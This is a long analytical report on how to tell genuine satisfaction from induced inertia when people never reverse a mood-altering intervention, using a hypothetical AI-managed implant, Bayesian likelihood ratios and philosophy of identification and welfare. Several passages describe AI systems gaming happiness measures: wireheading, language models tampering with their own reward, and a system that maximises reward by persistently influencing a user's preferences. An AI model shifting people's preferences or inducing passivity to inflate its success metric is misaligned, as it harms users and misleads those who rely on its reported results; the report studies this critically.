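# Telling real satisfaction from induced inertia when nobody uses the undo option

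## Why an unused undo option says little

Brain stimulation, drugs, persuasion and AI systems can each change a person's mood, motives or preferences. In this report, an intervention is a deliberate change of this kind, and the intervener is whoever or whatever makes it. The intervener may want the intervention to look successful. Many interventions can be reversed, at least for a while. For example, a doctor can switch off a stimulator, and a patient can stop taking a pill. When someone could undo an intervention but doesn't, it is natural to conclude that they are satisfied with it.

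In an imaginary case, a company runs an AI system whose task is to make its users happy. One user, Ruth, is fifty-one, restless in her job, teaching herself the cello and in the middle of a quarrel with her brother. She agrees to let the system adjust a small implant that affects mood, and within a month she feels calm. An undo button on her phone would return her, in a day or so, to the way she felt before. She knows this, pressing it is free, and nobody would stop her. A year later she has never pressed it, and the company counts her as a satisfied user.

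Two different explanations fit those facts. Ruth may have compared her new life with her old one and found it better. That would be real satisfaction, a positive attitude to one's changed condition that rests on one's own informed assessment and experience of it. Or the implant may have damped her drive to change things, so that she leaves the cello in its case, the quarrel unmended and the button untouched, all for the same reason. That would be induced inertia, a state, caused by the intervention, in which a person does not seek change whether or not the condition is good for them. It takes several forms, some of them pleasant. Either explanation would lead us to expect her non-reversal, the fact that she could have undone the intervention and has not.

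### Wireheading and the appeal of an undo button

This worry is older than any such product. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts an exchange that began with a 2002 book by Bill Hibbard, who proposed programming a future superintelligence to maximise human happiness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how such a program would measure its success. Hibbard and others replied that a machine that mistook a count of smiley faces for happiness could hardly be called intelligent. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question. The program would still need some measure to stand in for happiness, and raising that measure may be easier than improving people's lives.

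Wireheading, the extreme version, means producing the feeling of reward without what made it worth having. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, compares it to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that registers how satisfied the agent is. The term comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres, and that mothers left their nursing pups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a rate of up to 7,000 presses an hour. Even such frequent pressing is weak evidence that the rats were doing well, because the stimulation acted directly on their reward system. When someone has altered an agent's reward system in this way, its failure to use an undo option is unlikely to be better evidence, since that only requires doing nothing.

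AI researchers also use "wireheading" for a system that tampers with the measurement of its own reward, the subject of *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). In Ruth's case, that measurement happens inside Ruth.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider a very powerful machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires. They think it could do this better by rewiring people to be perfectly content lying quietly on the ground than by building a world that suits their current desires. One reason is that a single person's preferences are often incoherent, so no world could satisfy them all. Another is that different people's desires conflict. Rewriting the desires avoids both problems. People rewired this way would not use an undo option if they had one.

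Nobody has built the machine in that thought experiment, but making people's lives go better is already a research goal. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, call for AI systems that actively support human flourishing. They warn that people's preferences often differ from what is good for them, as when a user would rather have flattery than the truth. They also want users to keep control over what a system pursues on their behalf.

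An undo button looks like a good way to keep that decision with the user. A careful defence of the idea comes from medicine, where deep brain stimulation (a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver current to a chosen region of the brain) competes with operations that permanently destroy a little tissue. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those that are reversible in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning that the person has some control over when and whether the earlier state returns. A cold is temporary but not reversible in this sense, because the sufferer can't choose to end it. This control lets a patient find out what the treatment is like for her and then decide again, whereas an irreversible operation requires her to decide once, in advance. If she accepted the risk of a side effect and it turns out to be unbearable, she can reverse the treatment.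 She can also try what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls a transformative experience, one that is both radically new and likely to change the person who has it, without committing herself to it.

Ruth's button is assumed to undo the change completely, but turning off a real device may not. Pugh cites research on patients with movement disorders who kept some benefits after the current was turned off, following more than four and a half years of stimulation.

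The fact that a patient's deep brain stimulator is still running does not establish that she is still choosing to use it. In *The Moral Obligation to Prioritize Research Into Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh, Tan and colleagues (2018) say that a patient with severe anorexia who chooses to continue stimulation is still making active choices, together with her treatment team. That may well be true of a patient whom clinicians see often and question closely.

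### When the intervention reaches the wish to undo it

An undo option protects Ruth only if she notices that something is wrong, minds it, thinks of going back, and brings herself to act. The button guarantees that going back will work if she tries it. An intervention on her mood or motives can prevent any of the earlier steps.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two ways a treatment can interfere with a patient's later decisions. It may affect her capacity to decide at all, or it may affect which option she chooses. A capacity test would detect only a loss of capacity. Ruth could explain exactly what pressing the button would do and still leave it alone because the implant has stopped her from minding.

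Pugh partly agrees, accepting that a transformative treatment may change the very values a patient uses to decide, especially in psychiatry, where changing them may be the aim. His main example is a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation restored his movement but brought on a mania that left him incompetent to decide. The man chose to continue, even though it meant living on a psychiatric ward. His choice counts because he made it with the stimulator off, when he was competent again, and Ruth has made no such choice.

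*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the problem a mathematical form. In its toy example, a man called Bob is in either a natural or an influenced state of mind. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy material, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. A single idle step therefore completely reverses the influence. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the material, even if he becomes a believer, while influenced Bob wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences.

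Suppose training rewards the system according to how Bob rates each step at the time. He rates the first exposure −100, because his preferences haven't changed yet, and every later one +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so the system maximizes reward by influencing him indefinitely. Checking in with Bob may not help, as Carroll and colleagues observe, because a person in his position may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

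The same example is also a reason not to assume that Bob was manipulated. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. Someone changed by good teaching may not want to go back either. Bob may refuse to return because he was helped or because he was manipulated, and the example's structure doesn't show which.

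A safeguard can easily have this weakness without anyone noticing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system that optimises for a person's current preferences risks shifting them in undesirable ways. Judging the result by the person's preferences at the end doesn't solve the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes several constraints on how an AI system may change a person over time. One, called reflective endorsement, uses the person's final preferences to measure how dissatisfied they are with the course of events. Dissatisfaction is high if they would then prefer some readily available revision. This is very close to checking whether they would press an undo button, and a thoroughly inert Ruth would show no dissatisfaction. The paper also proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's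 preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. That constraint could catch Ruth's case, but it requires an estimate of what she would have been like otherwise, which a year without pressing the button doesn't provide.

### What a signal is worth

A signal is an observable fact that is more likely under satisfaction than under inertia, or the reverse. Its reliability is how well it separates the two when nobody is trying to influence it. Its manipulability is how easily an intervener can produce it without producing real satisfaction. An unused undo option is a poor signal on both counts, because inert people also leave the option unused, and an intervener who induces inertia produces the signal as well. Five other signals look more promising: agreement with the values the person held before the intervention; the range of her pursuits and her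 interest in new things; candid reports to people she trusts; the judgement of informants who know her and report on how she is doing; and her answers about life without the intervention, whether she imagines it while the intervention is active or answers with it switched off.

Comparing them takes a little arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a signal is the probability of seeing it if the person is satisfied, divided by the probability of seeing it if she is inert. A ratio of 1 means the signal is worthless, and the further the ratio lies from 1 in either direction, the more the signal is worth. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule for changing one's mind:

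posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1.

Suppose Ruth is either satisfied or inert, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that 95% of satisfied people leave the undo button alone (a few press it out of curiosity), as do 90% of inert people (a few press it because a relative nags them), while some better signal appears in 70% of satisfied people and 20% of inert people. These numbers, like the others below, are invented.

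| What the observer sees | If satisfied | If inert | Likelihood ratio | Chance of satisfaction, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button never pressed | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Button pressed | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Better signal present | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Better signal absent | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 27% |

A year without a reversal has shifted the observer's estimate that the person is satisfied by about one percentage point. Although 95% of satisfied people leave the button alone, that rate is informative only when compared with the rate among inert people. If the intervention works so well that 99% of inert people never press the button, the ratio of the first rate to the second falls just below 1, and an untouched button becomes very faint evidence against satisfaction.

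The better signal has limits too. An observer who began at 20% would reach only 47% on seeing it.

An unused button seems persuasive probably because people are thinking of a third group, those who dislike the change and are still able to act. Suppose the satisfied, the inert and the discontented are equally common at first, and only 10% of the discontented leave the button alone. After a year without a press, the chance that Ruth is discontented drops from 33% to 5%, and the chance that she is satisfied rises from 33% to 49%. This is real information, and a good reason to provide the button. But the button is good at detecting people who want to go back, and inert people don't want to, so the chance that she is inert also rises, from 33% to 46%.

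### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios for several signals is valid only if the signals are independent within each state. Among satisfied people, showing one signal must not change the chance of showing another, and the same must hold among the inert.

Later days without a press add almost no evidence, because whatever kept Ruth from pressing the button on Monday, contentment or flatness, is still present on Tuesday. If an observer mistakenly treated each day as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, thirty days would raise their estimate that she is satisfied from 50% to about 84%.

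Suppose Ruth tells both the observer and a friend that she is happy, and the friend, who has nothing else to go on, repeats this to the observer. Ruth's report has a ratio of 3.5, which takes the observer to 78%. The friend would repeat her words whether she was satisfied or inert, so the second report has a ratio of 1 and the observer should stay at 78%. Treating the friend's report as separate evidence, also with a ratio of 3.5, would give a combined ratio of 12.25 and wrongly take the observer to 92%. In general, the ratio for a second signal has to be calculated among people who already show the first.

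In less obvious cases, both signals share a cause. Suppose 75% of satisfied people and 12.5% of inert people are cheerful. A cheerful person shows each signal 90% of the time, and anyone else shows it 10% of the time. Each signal alone then appears in 70% of the satisfied and 20% of the inert, as before, but both appear together in 61% of the satisfied and 11% of the inert. The joint ratio is about 5.5 rather than 12.25, and the observer ends up 85% confident that the person is satisfied.

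The joint ratio can't exceed 6, however many such signals the observer collects, because they can only show that Ruth is cheerful, and cheerfulness is only six times as common among the satisfied. (An intervener able to raise cheerfulness by itself would change all of these signals at once.) With five such signals, multiplying their ratios as if the signals were independent would put the probability that Ruth is satisfied at 99.8%, when it can't exceed 86%. A third signal that also depended on cheerfulness would raise that probability from 85% to 86%, while one with the same rates of 70% and 20% but no connection to cheerfulness would raise it to 95%.

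## What satisfaction and inertia are

Asking how often satisfied people and inert people leave a button alone assumes that satisfaction and inertia are different states. On one influential definition, they barely differ. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes satisfaction as a state of a person's whole mind that consists only in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". If he is right, Ruth may be satisfied with her implant simply because she has no inclination to press the undo button.

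### Satisfaction as an absence

Frankfurt came to this definition while working on a different problem, how to tell which of a person's desires are truly her own. He began, in 1971, with the idea that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, a first-order one. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, explains the idea through Frankfurt's three addicts, who all want the drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on that desire, the willing addict is glad when he does, and the "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict's second-order desire shows what he really wants.

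The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire about a desire should have any special authority. It is still a desire, and someone may have it as thoughtlessly as the wanton has his craving. Suppose Ruth wants to stay calm, and also wants to want this. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but would itself need support from a fourth, and so on, and stopping at any level looks arbitrary.

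Frankfurt first tried to use a decision to stop the regress. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes his comparison with arithmetic, in which someone who has checked a sum and has no remaining doubt can reasonably stop because she expects every further check to agree. In the same way, a person can commit herself to a desire without reservation. But people also make decisions that leave them dissatisfied, as Rostbøll points out, so a decision doesn't guarantee that the person stands behind the desire.

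Frankfurt says that satisfaction requires no belief, feeling, attitude or intention. If it consisted in approving of one's condition, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with her approval, and the regress would start again. On his account, a satisfied person doesn't have to do anything, so nothing needs further approval.

This makes satisfaction very easy to achieve. Frankfurt even allows that a satisfied person's condition might be improvable with no net loss, and that she might know this and not care. That nearly describes Ruth and her free button. Not pressing the button still isn't quite the same as satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense, because someone could long to press it and be too frightened to do so. But once an observer has ruled out hidden longings of that kind, little else is needed to establish that the person is satisfied.

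In the earlier example with three equally common groups, after a year without a press, Ruth was about as likely to be inert as satisfied. If inert people count as satisfied because they have no inclination to change, that definition alone raises the chance that she is satisfied from 49% to 95%.

### Depression, ennui and the reflective reply

The philosophers Michael Bratman and David Velleman both objected that a depressed person may have no desire to change her will and yet not identify with it, as Gorman (2020) summarises in *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance*. Velleman makes the same point about ennui. In a passage that Peeters quotes, he attributes the lack of will in such cases to a psychic force that we usually regard as pathological or alien.

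Bratman's own account, in *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), is that a person identifies with a desire by deciding to treat it as a reason and actually treating it as one when she deliberates and plans. Ruth would meet this condition if, for example, she turned down a promotion because she valued her new calm and expected the job to spoil it, but not if she just left the button alone out of listlessness.

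The objection doesn't apply to the many depressed people who badly want to change. Gorman describes Laura, a librarian with melancholic depression, a severe form that slows people down and takes away their pleasure in things. Laura still cares about her books, her friends and her job, but she can't get out of bed. She wants to be moved by a desire to go to work, but she has no such desire. Gorman calls this a volitional gap. The gap distresses her, so she isn't satisfied on Frankfurt's definition either.

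The people who do fit his definition are those who have become resigned. Gorman thinks they are a minority, and suggests that resignation may develop gradually, as a person gives up wishes about her own motives that have repeatedly failed to move her to act. If an implant worked this way, Ruth might complain in the early months and then stop. An observer who saw only the later months would find her about as calm as a satisfied user.

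Velleman reports in *Self to Self* that Frankfurt thought boredom, a lack of any compelling interests, "threatens the extinction of the active self". Yet in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) accepts that people may consent to their own attitudes "in weary resignation", and that this consent still makes the attitudes theirs. The two views are compatible if Frankfurt is asking whether a person's attitudes are her own, because a resigned person's attitudes can be hers without her life going well. But then the company is claiming something other than Frankfurt's satisfaction when it counts Ruth as a satisfied user.

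Frankfurt tried to exclude mere passivity. He wrote that the absence of any urge to change must be reflective, meaning that it must derive from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll replies that Frankfurt faces a dilemma. If satisfaction requires no judgement or attitude at all, it isn't clear how it can rest on an evaluation, and evaluating one's condition seems to involve comparing it with some alternative. If satisfaction does require a judgement, the regress may return.

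A modest version of Frankfurt's reply seems to survive this. Ruth could look over her job, her music and her family, find nothing that troubles her, and stop there. She has evaluated her life but not the evaluation itself, so no regress begins. The reflective condition would then be about whether what she thinks of her life causes her lack of any urge to change it. Suppose she learns that her brother is seriously ill. If her contentment depends on how she sees her life, the news should disturb it. If the implant has damped her motives, she may understand the news, agree that it is terrible, and go on as before.

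This link would separate some satisfied people from some inert ones, but an intervention could also corrupt the evaluation. Rostbøll describes a willing addict who approves of his craving because of the addiction. Rostbøll argues that we need to know how such a person came to be satisfied to judge his case. He borrows several tests from the philosopher Richard Double, including whether the person has true beliefs about his own motives and whether he is willing to examine them impartially.

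Frankfurt's definition is also too strict in one respect, since it excludes anyone with even a slight inclination to change. He regarded ambivalence, in which a person is on both sides of an inner conflict, as a disease of the will. Feldman and Hazlett disagree (*In Defense of Ambivalence*). Their example is Sergio, who is fond of his boyfriend but finds him shallow, and would be miserably lonely without him. Sergio is better off remaining ambivalent than resolving the conflict by leaving. Likewise, Ruth might sometimes miss her old restlessness, even hold her thumb over the button for a minute, and still be satisfied on the whole.

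### Endorsement that is informed and one's own

The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner requires much more than the absence Frankfurt describes. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he identifies a person's welfare with authentic happiness. He defines happiness as a positive response to one's own life that combines a judgement that it is going well by one's own standards with a feeling of fulfilment. The response is authentic only if it is informed and the values behind it are the person's own rather than the result of indoctrination or manipulation. Real satisfaction is much closer to Sumner's account than to Frankfurt's. Someone who feels nothing about her life does not meet Sumner's standard, because she has no positive response to it.

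For Sumner, a missing piece of information matters if it would change the person's response, given her own priorities, so people don't have to know everything about their lives. If learning that the company adjusts her implant to discourage cancellations would change how Ruth feels, she isn't properly informed until she knows it. But an intervention can make this condition trivial to meet. If the implant prevents her from minding anything, no fact would change her response, so she counts as informed however little she knows.

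Much then depends on the requirement that her values be her own, which is hard to apply when a device has changed her motives. It seems better to ask whether the intervention has left her able to question and revise her values than to rule out every value the implant altered. That stricter reading would also disqualify a patient who regains her interest in life by taking an antidepressant.

Sumner's demand for a positive response matters because an inert person may have no unmet desires. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, argues that depression can remove a person's desires entirely. He cites the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's description of concentration camp prisoners who lay on their bunks and no longer reacted to threats or punishment. A simple desire theory of welfare holds that a life goes badly only when it frustrates the person's present desires, which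 implies that nothing was going badly for these prisoners. Tully finds that absurd. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, defends the desire theory, arguing that the problem arises only when a depressed person has no feelings at all and that this weakens the objection. Even if Yu is right about welfare, an intervener who judged success by the number of frustrated desires could improve the measured result by removing desires.

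### Lost initiative

Several different states could stop Ruth from seeking change. Brain injury provides the clearest examples of one of them, lost initiative, which is a failure to start things. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describe a range of severity. People with apathy, at the mild end, still begin activities and respond emotionally to major events, but less intensely and for less time. Patients with akinetic mutism, at the severe end, are awake but hardly move or speak. The neurologist Dominique Laplane introduced the term "loss of psychic self-activation" for a syndrome in which people show almost no initiative and have no spontaneous mental activity, although prompting from outside can temporarily restore their activity.

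Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one such patient for three years. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, suffered a circulatory collapse after a heroin overdose and spent 15 days in a coma. The episode damaged his basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Left alone, he neither spoke nor began any activity. He didn't complain unprompted, though he acknowledged that he was ill and had trouble with his voice, language and memory. When his doctors questioned him, he reported complete mental emptiness and said he had no feelings, but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. The doctors could not provoke any feelings in him. His anxiety was low, and he reported no significant depressive symptoms.

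The drugs that doctors tried for his lack of drive during the first 15 months made no difference. By three years, however, LD had partly recovered. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly, and reported that he had stronger emotions and more mental activity and was dreaming again. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. He still had serious difficulty planning complicated actions.

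LD is a single patient with widespread brain damage, and nobody intended the change. But his case shows that a person can have almost no drive, no complaint and no obvious distress, and still give a revealing answer to a direct question. If there had been an undo button beside his bed in the first months, he probably wouldn't have pressed it, and he would have counted as satisfied under Frankfurt's bare definition.

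Milder cases can be more confusing. Palmisano and colleagues note that some people with brain injuries talk readily about their goals and plans but lack the drive to begin. If Ruth were like this, she could sincerely tell a visitor that music mattered to her and still leave the cello in its case.

### Craving, adaptation and the pull of the present

A person may also stay with an intervention because she craves it, whether or not she enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting something, which makes an animal pursue it, from liking it, which is the pleasure it gives. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat, but did not increase the facial reactions that rats show to tastes they like. People who compulsively stimulate their own brains may be in a similar position. Such a person is inert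 in the sense used here, even though she is active, because the craving stops her from seeking a way out.

Depression can separate wanting from liking in the opposite direction. Tully cites research on depressed people who expect little pleasure from activities, and so don't seek them out, but enjoy them when they happen. If the implant had this effect, Ruth might never take out the cello but still love playing it when a friend handed it to her. An observer who saw her only at such moments would miss her loss of initiative and overestimate how well she was doing.

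Preferences can also adapt to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster analysed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. As Rostbøll summarises it, people reduce the discomfort of wanting what they can't have by unconsciously adjusting their preferences to what is possible. Elster distinguished this from addiction, which he thought depended more on the addictive thing itself than on the mind's general tendency to adapt.

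This kind of adaptation can happen even with an undo button, because the button restores only Ruth's mood, not the rest of her old life. During a year of calm, her cello teacher may have given her place to another student, and her brother may have stopped calling. If she now thinks she can't get the lessons or the relationship back, she may persuade herself that she never cared much about them. The implant would then have caused her inertia indirectly, by leading her to neglect her cello and her brother.

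Status quo bias, the most ordinary of the four forms, is a tendency to favour the present arrangement just because it is the present one. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in a 1988 paper that reported experiments and records of real choices. In the experiments, people chose an option more often when told it was the existing arrangement. The records showed that new Harvard employees were more likely than established ones to choose recently introduced health plans. The established employees could have switched, but the fact that they stayed was weak evidence that they preferred their old plans.

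Ruth presumably had this bias before she had the implant. The implant changed her status quo, so the same bias that might once have kept her from agreeing to the device now keeps her from giving it up. She may still be perfectly well, since people can have status quo bias and enjoy their condition. The bias is more a reason to discount her inaction as evidence of satisfaction than a reason to worry about her.

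### What each form predicts

These differences affect what an observer should expect from the five signals. The entries below are predictions based on the descriptions above and assume that nobody is trying to produce a particular result. The last column covers both hypothetical questioning, done while the intervention is active, and off-state questioning, done after it has been suspended and its effects have faded.

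| State | Earlier values | Range of pursuits | Candid reports | Informants | Answers about life without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real satisfaction | Her life fits them, or she can explain why they changed | Stays broad, or changes direction | Positive and specific, with some complaints | See her engaged with her life | Usually prefers to keep it, both on and off |
| Lost initiative | She may state them but doesn't act on them | Shrinks, but may recover briefly with prompting | Few unprompted complaints; emptiness if asked | Notice that she starts nothing | Indifferent while on; may want to stay off once drive returns |
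| Craving without enjoyment | The craving crowds them out | Narrows to one source of reward | Strong wanting, little pleasure | Notice preoccupation | May ask for it back without expecting to enjoy it |
| Adapted preferences | She plays down those she can no longer pursue | May be broad within what seems possible | Sincere contentment | Old friends may notice lower hopes | Old wishes may return only when old options do |
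| Status quo bias | Little change | Little change | Mild contentment; has never got round to deciding | Notice nothing wrong | Tends to favour whichever state she is in |

Lost initiative and craving should show in a person's behavior, but adapted preferences and status quo bias may hardly show at all. For status quo bias, it is probably most useful to change the default, so that the implant stays off after a pause unless Ruth asks for it again. A satisfied user would have a reason to ask. This does little to separate satisfaction from craving, since someone with a craving would ask too, and it is harsh on anyone whose illness returns when the device is off.

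A signal's reliability therefore depends on which kinds of inertia are common. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of satisfied people keep a wide range of pursuits, as do 80% of people with adapted preferences or status quo bias, but only 20% of people who have a craving or have lost initiative. If four in five inert people have a craving or have lost initiative, 32% of inert people keep a wide range. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and seeing a wide range would raise an observer's estimate that Ruth is satisfied from 50% to 71%. If only one inert person in five has a craving or has lost initiative, 68% of inert people keep a wide range, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the estimate rises only to 54%.

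We therefore can't apply a likelihood ratio from one intervention to another without asking what kind of inertia each tends to cause. A test that works well for a drug that dulls people's emotions may be nearly useless for an AI system that gradually persuades them to expect less.

### Contentment that is induced but not inert

Now suppose that the implant causes all of Ruth's contentment, but she is still busy and clear-headed. She practises the cello every day, has made peace with her brother and has started learning Italian. She understands how the device works and knows that the company makes money if she keeps it. Every few months she talks the decision over with a friend who dislikes the idea. She keeps the implant, knowing that she would be as restless as before without it.

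Frankfurt argues that what matters is how a person now manages the attitudes she finds in herself, wherever they came from. He disagrees with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. Ruth has examined her contentment and taken it on, so Frankfurt would have little difficulty regarding it as her own.

Rostbøll would ask whether what Ruth wants matches what she wants to want only because the implant leaves her unable to want anything else. He uses a distinction that Frankfurt himself drew, between doing something unavoidable for one's own reasons and doing it only because it is unavoidable. The match alone doesn't show which of these applies to Ruth.

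She does well on Sumner's information requirement, and she has the positive response to her life that LD lacked. Whether she meets his requirement that her values be her own depends on how strictly we read it. A reading that disqualifies her because a device helped shape her values would be hard to defend, since upbringing, friendship and medical treatment also change what people value, often without their choosing it. But a company profits from her contentment, which is a good reason to check it more carefully. The real case of a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder whom brain stimulation made happy raises similar questions.

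To tell satisfaction from inertia, we can check whether her contentment still depends on how her life is going. An implant that kept her equally content through bereavement, pain and the loss of her music would have made her inert, even if she still attended many Italian classes. If the implant only made contentment possible, she could still lose it. For example, if the device started to make her left hand tremble, she would notice that her playing had got worse, mind, ask the clinic whether a different setting would help, and press the button if it didn't.

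## Agreement with the person's earlier values

A tremor in her left hand would trouble Ruth only if she still cared about playing well. The implant may have partly shaped what she cares about now, so an observer might prefer to judge her new life by what she cared about before. Suppose that a month before the system first adjusted her mood, Ruth wrote a page about what mattered to her. She wanted to play a Bach suite from start to finish, make up with her brother and find work that didn't bore her. The proposed signal of real satisfaction is that her life a year later serves these earlier values.

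### The argument and its weak points

The argument for this signal needs four premises:

1. Before the intervention, Ruth had values that the intervention hadn't shaped.
2. An observer can find out what they were.
3. Most people who are really satisfied with a change still hold most of their earlier values, and live in ways that serve them.
4. An intervention that makes someone inert serves her earlier values only by luck.

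If all four are true, a life that serves her earlier values is more likely if Ruth is satisfied than if she is inert.

The argument requires only that Ruth's earlier values were unshaped by the implant. Her parents, teachers and employers all influenced her, and some of what she wanted may have been foolish. The page can also add evidence to signals that depend on her present cheerfulness, because she wrote it before the implant changed her mood.

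An inert person can match their earlier values by luck, because doing nothing serves some values very well. If Ruth had written that she wanted fewer arguments, lower bills and more evenings at home, an inert Ruth would achieve all three. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 80% of satisfied people and 70% of inert people live up to values like these. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.14, which raises an observer's probability that Ruth is satisfied from 50% to 53%. For values that require effort, such as the Bach suite, the figures might be 70% and 30%. The ratio is then 2.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 70%. The observer should therefore look mainly at the values on Ruth's page that she couldn't have lived up to by doing nothing.

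The most serious objection is to the third premise, since people may rightly outgrow their values. Perhaps Ruth took up the cello mainly to escape from a job she hated, and once she felt calmer, she found she would rather grow vegetables. If only 50% of satisfied people still live by their earlier values, compared with 30% of inert people, a match raises the observer's estimate that someone is really satisfied from 50% to 63%, instead of to 70%. A mismatch becomes even weaker evidence, lowering the estimate to 42% instead of 30%.

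### Contented people with dementia

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed about how much authority a person's earlier values keep once she no longer holds them. They argued about people with dementia who seem happy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) observed that we can consider such a person as she is now or over her whole life, of which dementia is only the final stage, and that what is best for her may depend on which view we take.

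Dworkin's best-known example, from 1993, is Margo. Her dementia is so severe that she can't recognise her family or remember anything of her life, yet she seems full of childish delight. Dworkin imagines that she signed a refusal of life-saving treatment before her illness and now has pneumonia, which doctors could easily cure but which will kill her untreated. He thought they should honour the refusal.

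The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska sets out Dworkin's reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Dworkin separated experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in what one values becoming a reality. Giving an adult the dolls she loved as a child is pointless if she would no longer enjoy them. But a sailor who cared about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought doctors could likewise still serve Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, although she no longer understands that interest. He also argued that because Margo can no longer act from conviction or a sense of who she is, her earlier decision is the only autonomous one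 available.

Dresser objected that a decision made today affects only the present and the future, and can't repair the frustration of interests a patient no longer has. She also questioned whether a person survives such a drastic psychological change. If not, the refusal is one person's instruction about another's treatment. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she again supported limits on directives' power, citing the shortcomings of deciding in advance and our duties to people with disabilities.

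Jaworska takes a middle position. She accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but disputes a crucial premise in each of his arguments, according to a passage from her 1999 article quoted in the Diversity Reading List, a catalogue of philosophy texts. She denies that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests, and that they have all lost the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world, and Alzheimer's disease can take away the second while leaving the first. A woman in the middle stages may care deeply about her family but be too confused to work out how to show it. Jaworska thinks the woman's current values should govern her care as long as she can still value anything, and that other people should help her act on them.

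This dispute over who should decide also affects how much a mismatch counts as evidence. Even Dworkin, who gave earlier values the most authority, did so only when a person could no longer form new convictions. Nobody in the dispute would hold a clear-headed Ruth to a page she has thoughtfully rejected. So when one of her old values has disappeared, an observer should ask whether anything has replaced it. If Ruth explains that she used to need the Bach suite to prove something to her father, and would now rather teach beginners, she still values things. If she says that playing and not playing are both fine, the implant may have removed a value without replacing it.

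Jaworska's distinction also applies to lost initiative, in which Ruth's current values and her earlier ones may agree while the implant fails both.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a person's earlier and later selves have less reason for concern about each other as the psychological ties between them weaken. That is plausible for advanced dementia, but applying it to interventions would make the signal easier to evade, because the company could reduce the weight of Ruth's earlier values by changing her more.

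### Choices that change the chooser's standards

Dementia is an extreme comparison for someone who can reason as well as Ruth can. Some ordinary choices also change the standards by which people later judge them. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options appear without removing any. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would consider themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that this test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Ruth may be glad she has the implant, but she might have been just as glad if she had refused it. Paul and Sunstein think some measure of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives are comparable.

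In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the problem with a man who values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he comes to value parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 4. He is now glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. An obvious fix is to require his approval both before and after the nudge. This nudge would fail that test because he would have objected beforehand.

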